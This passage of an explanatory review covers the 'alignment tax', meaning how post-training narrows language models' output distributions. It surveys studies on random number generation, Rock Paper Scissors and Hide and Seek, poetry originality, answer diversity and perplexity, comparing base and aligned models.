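# Alignment tax: do gains on standard benchmarks come at the cost of other abilities in language models?

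## What post-training changes and what "alignment tax" means

An alignment tax is the performance a language model loses on some task when its developers train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Researchers first used the phrase for drops on standard test sets, such as reading comprehension and translation. A later complaint is that scores on standard tests rise while the model gets worse at things those tests leave out, such as producing random numbers, writing original poems or covering the range of answers a question allows. Both complaints concern how training changes the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers.

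### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers.

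Temperature is a setting that changes how the program draws the next token without changing the model. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Raising T makes them more even, while lowering it shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, until near zero the program takes the most probable token every time.

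A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Because it continues text, it does not always answer a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained in the paper, wrote about the frog.

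### What each stage does to the probabilities

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. In this literature, an "aligned model" is any post-trained model, whether or not it is safe or has good values.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the examples teach the model to follow instructions. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. InstructGPT's SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Because probabilities add up to one, making the example answers more probable makes other continuations less probable.

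Preference optimisation comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. Finally, the language model wrote answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty, weighted by β, grew as the model moved away from its SFT version.

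This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For each possible answer,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ a constant that makes the total one.

Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The ideal trained model, which real training only approximates, gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild preference into near-certainty. If two answers have equal rewards, the ideal model keeps their old ratio.

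*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Because rewards determine the new probabilities, DPO can use the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one in place of a reward. Training takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their ratios. This gap can widen even if only the rejected answer's probability changes. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found that more than 96% of the gap in a small Qwen model came from lowering the probability of rejected answers. The probability of preferred answers barely changed, though Yuan's recipe included an extra SFT term that held it in place.

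A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers. In mathematics, for example, only correct answers earn a reward. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes an early phase of RLVR in which performance climbs quickly while entropy falls. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

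How much each training stage contributes to the narrowing varies. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured an average entropy per token of 1.175 nats in a base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 3.2, then 2.9, then 2.2 equally likely tokens, with most of the fall at DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that SFT accounted for the larger drop in Olmo 3, a family of open models from one developer with published versions from every stage. They measured output diversity as how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. In the line that learns to reason step by step, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4 points. In the general-purpose line, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. The two papers' measures are not equivalent,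 since a model can vary its wording a good deal and still give the same answer. Still, a claim such as "DPO causes the loss" should specify the training recipe.

### One right answer, or a spread of answers

Whether narrowing does harm depends on the task. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on one of six options and 2% on each of the others. On a multiple-choice question where the favoured option is correct, the model is right nine times in ten. But if the prompt asks for the roll of a fair die and the favoured option is "four", the model answers "four" 90% of the time, while a fair die shows four about 17% of the time.

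Raising the temperature to 2 makes the die rolls more even by cutting the share of fours to about 57%, but it also cuts accuracy on the multiple-choice question to 57%. However, a model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so it is mathematically possible for a model to put 90% on the answer to a question and a sixth on each face of a die. The example shows how concentrating probability on one answer can help on one task and hurt on another, but not whether training has to make the model do this on every task.

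*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes the same distinction between typical benchmark tasks, which have a single correct answer, and tasks that require a distribution of answers. The second kind needs different scoring, because a benchmark that grades one answer per question will miss a skewed distribution, just as one roll cannot show that a die is loaded. Testers have to sample many answers to the same prompt or read the probabilities directly.

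Some tasks fall between the two. A hard mathematics problem has one right answer, but a user who can check answers may be happy to try many times. Researchers score this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many tries it gets. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem scores 10% with one try but about 97% with 32. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similar reversal in practice, with a Tulu 3.1 model doing better than its pre-RLVR version at 16 tries and worse at 256.

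### A history of the term

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and used the phrase to mean the competence that someone gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what they want. The *alignment tax* page on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, uses the term broadly to include extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning the system removes everything useful about it.

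Researchers working on language models narrowed the term to losses that tests can measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for a tax at Anthropic before the company had published any RLHF results. They used a light intervention, placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the model's input, and ran the same tests with and without them. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did worse with the conversations, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the conversations lowered scores slightly, by an amount that depended little on model size, although changes in formatting moved the scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might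 still reduce other abilities.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the RLHF used to train it lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer unaligned models.

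To reduce these performance drops, they paired each reinforcement learning update with one that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. This reduced the drops on all the datasets and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD version 2 and translation. Human preference for its answers hardly changed. A more obvious fix, a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, worked less well. It greatly reduced reward and never fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP. The contrast suggests that much of the tax was forgetting, which further training on pretraining text could partly undo.

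In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that whether RLHF raised or lowered benchmark scores depended on model size. They applied RLHF to models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged the results over seven question-answering and language tests. Small models scored lower after RLHF, an alignment tax they called "severe". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored the same as before when it contained some. RLHF therefore seems more likely to have made these larger models better at recognizing what answer was expected than to have taught them new facts. Bai and colleagues note that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited the large models best.

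They also noticed the other effect, writing that language models after reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions". They treated this mostly as a practical difficulty and did not count it as part of the tax. A rigidly formatted test may offer only answers that the trained model would hardly ever write, and a model whose outputs vary little is a poor source of new training data.

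In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tax during training. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then repeatedly sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The remedies they tried reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. These results do not conflict with those of Bai and colleagues, by whose standards a 3-billion-parameter model is small.

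They measure slightly different quantities, however. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the aligned model's score. Lin and colleagues subtracted from the instruction-tuned model's score instead, so their figure excludes any gains or losses from SFT. Two published taxes are comparable only if they use the same starting point and the same tests.

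The older sense is still in use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding alignment-related text to the pretraining data, reports that average benchmark performance fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. An average is a poor guide to the loss on any one task, because losses can vary widely. In Yuan's experiment, a single DPO recipe lowered scores by about half a point on extracting facts from company filings, 3.5 points on writing structured tool calls, and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the alignment tax as a set of trade-offs and recommends measuring safety, fit with preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

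Others use "alignment tax" for the narrowing itself, as Liu does for answers that become alike. On 40% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten sampled answers from a post-trained model all meant the same thing. Disagreement between samples can't be used to detect uncertainty on these questions, because the model repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

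*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of coverage over many tries. It compares 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require using tools over several steps, with a simple prompt and forgiving software to help the base models act. On a simulated shopping site, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B did better than the base model on a single try. Over 128 tries, post-training raised the share of tasks solved every time from zero to 26%, but it also raised the share never solved from 12% to 44%.

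The alignment tax first meant a loss on standard benchmarks, which a developer could find by running them. A later claim, which West and Potts make about unpredictability and creativity, is that benchmark scores rise while abilities the benchmarks don't measure fall, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would miss the loss. People who make this claim may mean only that post-training lowers some ability, that the ability falls in the same models whose benchmark scores rise, or, most strongly, that the scores cannot rise unless the ability falls. InstructGPT shows why these meanings should be kept separate. Its reading and translation scores fell as people came to prefer its answers, but adding some pretraining text to the training mix recovered much of the loss and barely changed the preference.

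## The case that alignment trades unpredictability for benchmark scores

The editors of *I Am Code*, a book of poems by an AI model, complained that newer and more aligned models wrote worse poetry. West and Potts examined whether the loss was real and whether it extended to other tasks that require unpredictability. They tested models on generating random numbers, playing two games in which a predictable player loses, and writing short poems.

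To hold pretraining constant, they tested only models that began as Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with either 8 billion (8B) or 70 billion (70B) parameters. They compared the base model with four post-trained versions. Three come from the open Tulu 3 recipe. Tulu-SFT uses only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Tulu-DPO adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Tulu-Full also adds reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. Meta trained it with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers to a prompt and training on the best.

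Differences in pretraining data can't explain a gap between these models, because all of them started from the same weights. But the three Tulu versions are successive stages of a single recipe, so the experiments cover two independent recipes, not four.

### Picking a number from 0 to 10

West and Potts first asked each model for one random integer from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. They repeated the request until they had 1,500 usable answers per model. A uniform random generator would give each of the eleven numbers about 136 times.

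The base models came fairly close to even counts. Their most common answer was 7, but it did not dominate. The aligned versions chose 7 far more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. West and Potts measured the unevenness with Pearson's χ², which squares the gap between the actual and expected counts for each number, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the eleven results. Perfectly even counts score zero. The aligned models scored roughly ten or more times as high as the base models. Tulu-SFT was the most even of the four and Llama-Instruct the least.

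Extra size did not help. Every 70B version was more uneven than its 8B counterpart, including the base model.

People also like 7. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, and it returned 7 in 97% of calls, so its answers varied far less than people's.

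### Ten numbers at a time

West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in a single answer, so that the model had its earlier numbers in context. The overall counts became much more even. At 8B, the base model still had the most even counts, with a χ² of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the aligned models. At 70B, however, all three Tulu models (18.3 to 22.9) had more even counts than the base model (29.2), and only Llama-Instruct (43.6) had less even ones.

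However, a model can use each number about equally often without producing random sequences. If it never repeats a number within a sequence of ten, each sequence uses ten of the eleven options, so the totals over many sequences will be nearly even, whatever order the numbers come in.

A random sequence repeats itself quite often. The chance that a particular number fails to turn up in ten draws is (10/11)^10, or about 0.386, so it appears at least once with probability 0.614. With eleven numbers, the expected count of different values is 11 × 0.614, or 6.76. The other 3.24 draws, on average, repeat something already in the sequence. Three is the commonest number of repeats and occurs in about 38% of sequences. To have no repeats at all, the second draw must avoid one number, the third must avoid two, and so on, which gives

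10/11 × 9/11 × 8/11 × … × 2/11 ≈ 0.0015.

That is about one sequence in 650. Yet every aligned model, at both sizes, most often produced zero repeats, while both base models most often produced three, as random sequences would. The base models' distributions of repeat counts were closest to true randomness, followed by Tulu-SFT's and then those of the other aligned models.

Someone who knows that a model avoids repeats can rule out each number once it appears. By the tenth number only two candidates remain, so a guess will be right half the time instead of one time in eleven. The 70B Tulu models' overall counts are therefore more even across the numbers than their base model's, but their sequences are easier to predict. West and Potts also found that in Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full, the likely numbers depended heavily on the position in the sequence.

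More recent models also balance their choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 31B choose between two letters ten times, with a 50% chance for each, and showed it its earlier choices every time. It picked each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences. A fair coin would produce an even split in about a quarter of such sequences.

### Could the test conditions explain the gap?

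Aligned models have sharper probabilities than base models, but sampling at a higher temperature did not make the aligned 8B models' numbers as even as the base model's. In an appendix, West and Potts tried temperatures from 1.0 to 3.0 and, for each aligned model, used the lowest one at which the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. They suggest that raising the temperature mostly moves probability onto text that isn't a valid answer.

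If they are right about that, their control has a weakness. It matched entropy over the model's whole vocabulary, when it should have matched entropy over the eleven permitted numbers. Discarding every other token and then raising the temperature might work better, but ordinary temperature settings can be too low. Jang and colleagues found that on some of their tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer led the second most likely by more than 14 nats, which makes it over a million times as likely. Temperature divides that gap. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

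Other sampling settings explain little of the unevenness. Ansari avoided sampling and computed the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities, including the probability that the model stops after writing it. Ansari measured unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to reach the target distribution. When asked for an integer from 1 to 30, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 0.107 and Llama-Instruct scored 0.623. These figures apply at temperature 1 with every token available. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability. Across the models in Ansari's study, it typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

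Another worry is that discarded answers may have skewed West and Potts's results. They removed outputs that did not follow the instructions, which they describe as a small fraction for all models. If a model rarely produces a valid answer, the few that remain can be misleading. In Ansari's study, the base version of Mistral 7B looked like the most even model, at 0.061, but only 2.7% of its probability was on a valid number. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model the figure was 97.9%, so discarded answers are unlikely to account for its lead. Ansari tested no model larger than 8B, so it is still unclear whether discarded answers affected the 70B results.

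The differences in prompt wording are harder to dismiss. Because base models often ignore direct commands, West and Potts sometimes phrased their instructions differently for them. The aligned models received the chat format that their developers recommend, and Llama-Instruct also got a line calling it an expert at following human instructions. Ansari faced the same difficulty. The base models completed a pattern that began with two worked examples, while the tuned models continued from the word "Answer". This controls where the number appears, but the prompts still differ, as Ansari acknowledges. The examples may also have helped the base models by showing two different answers, 4 and 9.

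Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the weights. They took the difference between a base model's weights and those of its post-trained successor, then added fractions of that difference to the base model. As the fraction rose from zero to one, the average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.236 to 0.317 in OLMo 2 and from 0.198 to 0.459 in Qwen2.5. Prompt wording therefore can't explain the increase in those two families. Jang and colleagues did not run this test on Llama.

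Their ordinary comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama-Instruct contains an exception that bears directly on West and Potts's tasks. Post-training raised the distance from 0.05 to 0.41 on a fair coin and from 0.11 to 0.45 on a uniform choice from 1 to 5. But when the prompt asked for a 70/30 split, Llama-Instruct was almost exact, at 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the base model. On a five-way target with most of its weight at the two ends, both did badly, at 0.33 for the base model and 0.35 for Llama-Instruct.

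A model that spreads probability evenly will do well on any test where the ideal is a uniform spread, as it is in West and Potts's number tests and both their games. Their results show that the base model spreads its choices more evenly, but not that it is better at following whatever odds a prompt specifies. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that its advantage there is smaller and less consistent.

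### Games in which predictability loses

West and Potts accept that random number generation matters little in practice, since any program can call a random-number function. They used games to test whether predictability is harmful in a more complex setting.

In Rock Paper Scissors, a player who always plays rock will lose to anyone who notices. The best protection is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move, in this case one third. When both players do this, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

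Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's next-token probabilities. The model's prompt included the results so far. Before each round, the program added up the probabilities of the tokens that might begin each move's name, found the model's most likely move and played the move that beats it.

Suppose a model gives rock a probability of 0.5 and paper and scissors 0.25 each. The program plays paper. The model loses with rock half the time, ties with paper a quarter of the time and wins with scissors a quarter of the time, so its net score (wins minus losses) is 25 − 50, or −25 points. If the model gives rock 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, its net score falls to −85. A model that gives all three moves equal probability scores zero no matter what its opponent can see.

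The second game was a version of Hide and Seek. In each round the model picked a hiding place, and the program searched the place it predicted was most likely. Perfectly random hiding earns a net score of 71.4, which corresponds to seven hiding places, with the program finding the model one time in seven.

| Model | Rock Paper Scissors, 8B | Rock Paper Scissors, 70B | Hide and Seek, 8B | Hide and Seek, 70B |
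|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model has the best score in every column, but the margins vary widely. In Rock Paper Scissors, it leads Tulu-SFT by only 3.8 points at 8B. Even if all 5,000 rounds were independent, that lead would be a little over twice the gap that chance typically produces. In Hide and Seek, it leads the next-best model by more than 44 points at both sizes. The program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds and the 70B Tulu-Full in 66.8%.

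The base model is not a good player in absolute terms either. It loses at Rock Paper Scissors, and its most likely move tends to have a probability near 0.5, much like in the worked example above. But it never becomes as predictable as the aligned models. Each of them has rounds in which one move is more probable than any move ever is for a base model, and the 70B Llama-Instruct is sometimes almost certain to play a particular move. The aligned models also favor one move more strongly after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to the confidence people gain when a game is going well. The base models do not show this pattern consistently.

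The obvious objection is that real opponents don't have the program's access to a player's coming move. That access was imperfect, because the program predicted the move from the first token alone, while the move that counted came from the model's full reply. The resulting prediction errors would mostly make the program a weaker opponent.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested language models in 100-game matches of Rock Paper Scissors against ten strong bots from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The bots could see every past move but not the model's probabilities. With a simple prompt that left it free to choose, the model lost consistently. Telling it to choose randomly helped, but the bots could still exploit its habits. Misaki and Akiba then had the model write a string of random characters and compute its move from that string, for instance by adding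 up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by three. Its average score rose to about zero. An opponent can therefore exploit a model's predictability without seeing its probabilities. Misaki and Akiba did not compare base models with aligned ones, so their matches can't show how much of the weakness comes from post-training.

West and Potts also acknowledge that playing these games worse might be good for safety, because players use mixed strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings, where a more predictable AI could be safer for everyone else. But that predictability would hurt a user who wanted the model to bargain for them.

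### Can't the model just use a random-number tool?

A model can make a single random choice by writing code to do it, a remedy that predates West and Potts's paper. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) had the Mistral v0.3 model play Rock Paper Scissors 1,000 times, and it never chose paper. The model could state that the equilibrium was a third for each move, but when Silva told it to play that equilibrium, it chose scissors 75% of the time. When Silva asked it to make the choice in Python code first, it wrote a correct program that picked one of the three moves at random.

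The tool did not help when the model used the wrong odds. Silva changed one payoff in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The model should then have played heads one time in five, but its code still chose heads half the time.

Foster's tests of six models in November 2026 separate these two problems more carefully. In one task the prompt stated the odds and the model only had to follow them. Without a tool, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time the odds were unequal, even when its stated probability was only two in three. On average the six models missed the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

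In the other task, the models played a version of matching pennies and had to work out the odds themselves. One player's prize for matching was much larger on one action than on the other. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each action half the time, because the opponent could exploit any preference for the larger prize. With reasoning switched on and no tool, all six models went for the largest prize at least 95% of the time. In the original human experiment, 96% of people also went for the largest prize, so failing to mix the two actions does not prove that training damaged a model.

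Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning and found many replies in which they computed the equilibrium correctly but then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern in a similar game, where models work out the right strategy but don't carry it out.

When Foster offered the random-number tool in this game, the models differed in how often they used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 called it in nearly every decision, and an opponent could gain no measurable advantage against it. Gemma 4 called it in only 7% of the decisions where the prizes were unequal. Against Gemma 4 and three other models, an opponent who had studied a sample of their past choices could still earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

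A tool can therefore draw the random numbers, but the model must still recognise when it needs one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can generate fairly good random numbers with tools, or by working through a generator's steps in writing. It argues that both methods take too much computation for an agent that has to sample often, and proposes a built-in sampler that keeps track of its state between calls.

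West and Potts's first two experiments therefore matter less in practice, because an assistant with a random-number tool and a clear instruction to use it has little need for well-spread probabilities. Their finding about how training changes those probabilities still holds, and it matters more for tasks where nobody can list the options in advance.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

Poetry is one such task. West and Potts tested only the 70B models on it, because the smaller ones were noticeably worse. They prompted each model for a four-line poem on an everyday topic and continued until they had 20 poems of the right length. For the human judgements, they kept three models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full) and four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

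They then had people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, judge the poems in a series of contests. In each contest, participants compared 15 poems on the same topic, five from each model, two at a time. Some participants judged which poem was more original, others which was more pleasant, and others which they preferred. Four topics and three questions made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 comparisons in all. A statistical model then ranked the poems in each contest based on these comparisons.

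The base model wrote the winning poem in all four contests for originality but in none of the four for pleasantness, which Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full split evenly. Tulu-Full won two of the four preference contests, and the base model and Llama-Instruct won one each.

West and Potts also compared people's preferences with their rankings of the poems for pleasantness and originality. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation with preference averaged 0.34 for pleasantness and was −0.08 for originality, so how original people found a poem was almost unrelated to how much they liked it. On these numbers, training on human preferences would push a model somewhat towards pleasant verse but not towards original verse. West and Potts offer this as a possible explanation for the split.

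The difference is easy to see in the poems. The base model's winning entry on coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within". Of the five coffee poems the appendix lists under Llama-Instruct, three open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The main text credits one of these five to Tulu-Full, so at least one label is wrong. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly". Each of these poems is competent enough alone, and a reader notices the sameness only on seeing several together.

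This experiment is small, and some of its results are more secure than others. If every poem had the same chance of winning, the base model would win all four originality contests only one time in 81. Its failure to win any contest on pleasantness is much weaker evidence, since any given model would win none about one time in five. The two-one-one split on preference is very little evidence of a difference between the models. Each poem also took part in only eight comparisons on average, which is few for ranking 15 poems.

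The contest format may also favour the base model. West and Potts chose it because people usually judge art by its best examples rather than the average. That's reasonable, but it rewards a writer whose work varies a lot, even if many of the attempts fail. The base model won a preference contest even though its poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. A user who asks for only one poem would probably be happier with an aligned model, though an editor who can generate a hundred and keep the best might not be.

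It is also somewhat unclear what the originality votes measured. The base model's winning poem about sleep opens "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", in the diction of a much older poet. Participants could not tell from comparing two poems side by side whether a line was new or borrowed. They found the base model's poems more original than the assistants' poems, which tend to resemble one another, but the contests did not test whether experienced readers of poetry would agree.

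### Whether the loss is a trade

West and Potts say that post-training made these models more predictable. They also report that, among the models they tested, those with higher scores on a popular benchmark leaderboard tended to do worse on West and Potts's tasks. They call this an "effective trade-off", where "effective" limits the claim to the recipes then available.

West and Potts leave open whether the trade-off is inherent, and their experiments could not have settled the question. Each aligned model differs from its base in many ways, and they trained no new models, so they had none trained both to raise benchmark scores and to preserve randomness. A developer might have avoided much of the loss by adding examples of random choice to the training data, much as OpenAI added pretraining text when training InstructGPT.

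In West and Potts's results, 7 was already the base models' most common number. They suggest that the bias may begin in pretraining and grow stronger afterwards, a possibility West returned to in 2026.

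## Whether the losses appear across model families and other tasks

West and Potts tested only versions of Llama 3.1, while Jang and colleagues also tested random choices in OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. Other researchers have compared base and post-trained models from more than twenty families, on tasks as varied as naming a colour, predicting the next word of a news story and guessing whether someone will accept an offer. The post-trained models usually do worse, but some of these tasks have little to do with unpredictability, and on a few of them the post-trained models do better.

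### Different answers to the same question

A simple extension of the number tests is to ask a factual question many times and count the different answers. Liu did this with 200 TruthfulQA questions, drawing ten answers to each from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B. A program grouped similar answers into clusters, so ten clusters would mean all ten answers differed. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the post-trained model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained model.

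These clusters are based on wording. The program broke each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters ("water" gives wa, at, te and er) and joined two answers if at least 40% of the pairs found in either answer appeared in both. It can therefore separate answers that make the same point in different words, and will probably group answers that differ only by a "not".

Methods that try to compare meaning give conflicting results about whether character pairs overcount or undercount distinct answers. A model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers put all ten of the post-trained model's answers in one cluster for 79% of the full set of 790 questions, while comparing character pairs did so for 40%. Models that check whether each answer logically implies the other split the answers more finely, into 4.7 to 5.4 clusters on average. The comparison of 9.26 with 3.58 relies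 on character pairs alone.

It also relies on short answers. Liu cut every answer off at 40 tokens, then repeated the test on 50 questions with higher limits. The post-trained model's average rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so the increase doesn't mean that the model's answers varied more in content. But ten answers can form at most ten clusters, so the base model's lead on those questions could be at most 1.7 clusters at 200 tokens.

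The loss was smaller in other families. Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, averaged 8.01 clusters, against 9.28 for its base model. Tulu 3 averaged 9.31, against 9.46 for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, a difference that chance could easily produce. But in West and Potts's tests, the 8B Tulu 3 models were far more predictable than the same base model. A model can apparently keep its variety of wording on factual questions and still lose its ability to choose evenly.

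Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, treated each model as a population of simulated people and tested whether those people differed from one another in ways that randomness alone can't produce. In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation".

If everyone in a population has the same idea of a word, two answers from one person will differ about as much as two answers from different people, however noisy the answers are. If people have their own ideas, two answers from one person will be closer together than two from different people. The score for a word is the distance between people minus the distance within a person, divided by √2 and averaged over the population. A typical distance of 20 within a person and 42 between people gives (42 − 20)/√2, or 15.6. Real people averaged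 15.8 across 199 words. Raising a model's temperature tends to increase both distances, so it need not raise the score.

In the other task, participants judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. For real people, that probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

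Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. To simulate different people, they either raised the temperature or gave each simulated person a race, gender, age, home town and job. No model came close to human diversity, and the aligned model was generally less diverse than its partner. In four of the five pairs, the "non-aligned" partner had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison mostly concerns preference optimisation. One pair is not a clean before-and-after test because it compares Zephyr with Mistral-Instruct, and Zephyr's developers started from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral.

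### Predicting text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which West co-wrote, compared how well base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predict the next token. It measured this with perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens each time.

The RLHF models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models across nine collections of text. This is expected for web pages and scientific papers, which RLHF does not train a model to imitate. But the RLHF models also did worse on instruction-tuning data and on conversations with chat assistants, which resemble the text they were supposed to produce. Even after Li and colleagues trained every model further on text from each collection, the RLHF models still did worse, so the loss is at least not trivial to reverse.

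RLHF models wrote more predictable text than base models. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens in an RLHF model's answers appeared in 60 of the 100. That was nearly twice as many as for a base model, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling to give both models a similar overall variety of phrases. They suggest that the shared passages serve as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent.

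But overconfidence doesn't explain why the RLHF models predicted human-written text poorly. On that text, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. They were also worse at ranking which tokens were likely to come next, a test that doesn't depend on how confident a model is.

### Predicting people's choices

Much pretraining text records what people say and do, so a base model learns something about how people behave. Researchers increasingly use language models in place of participants in surveys and experiments. They usually choose post-trained models because these are easier to prompt.

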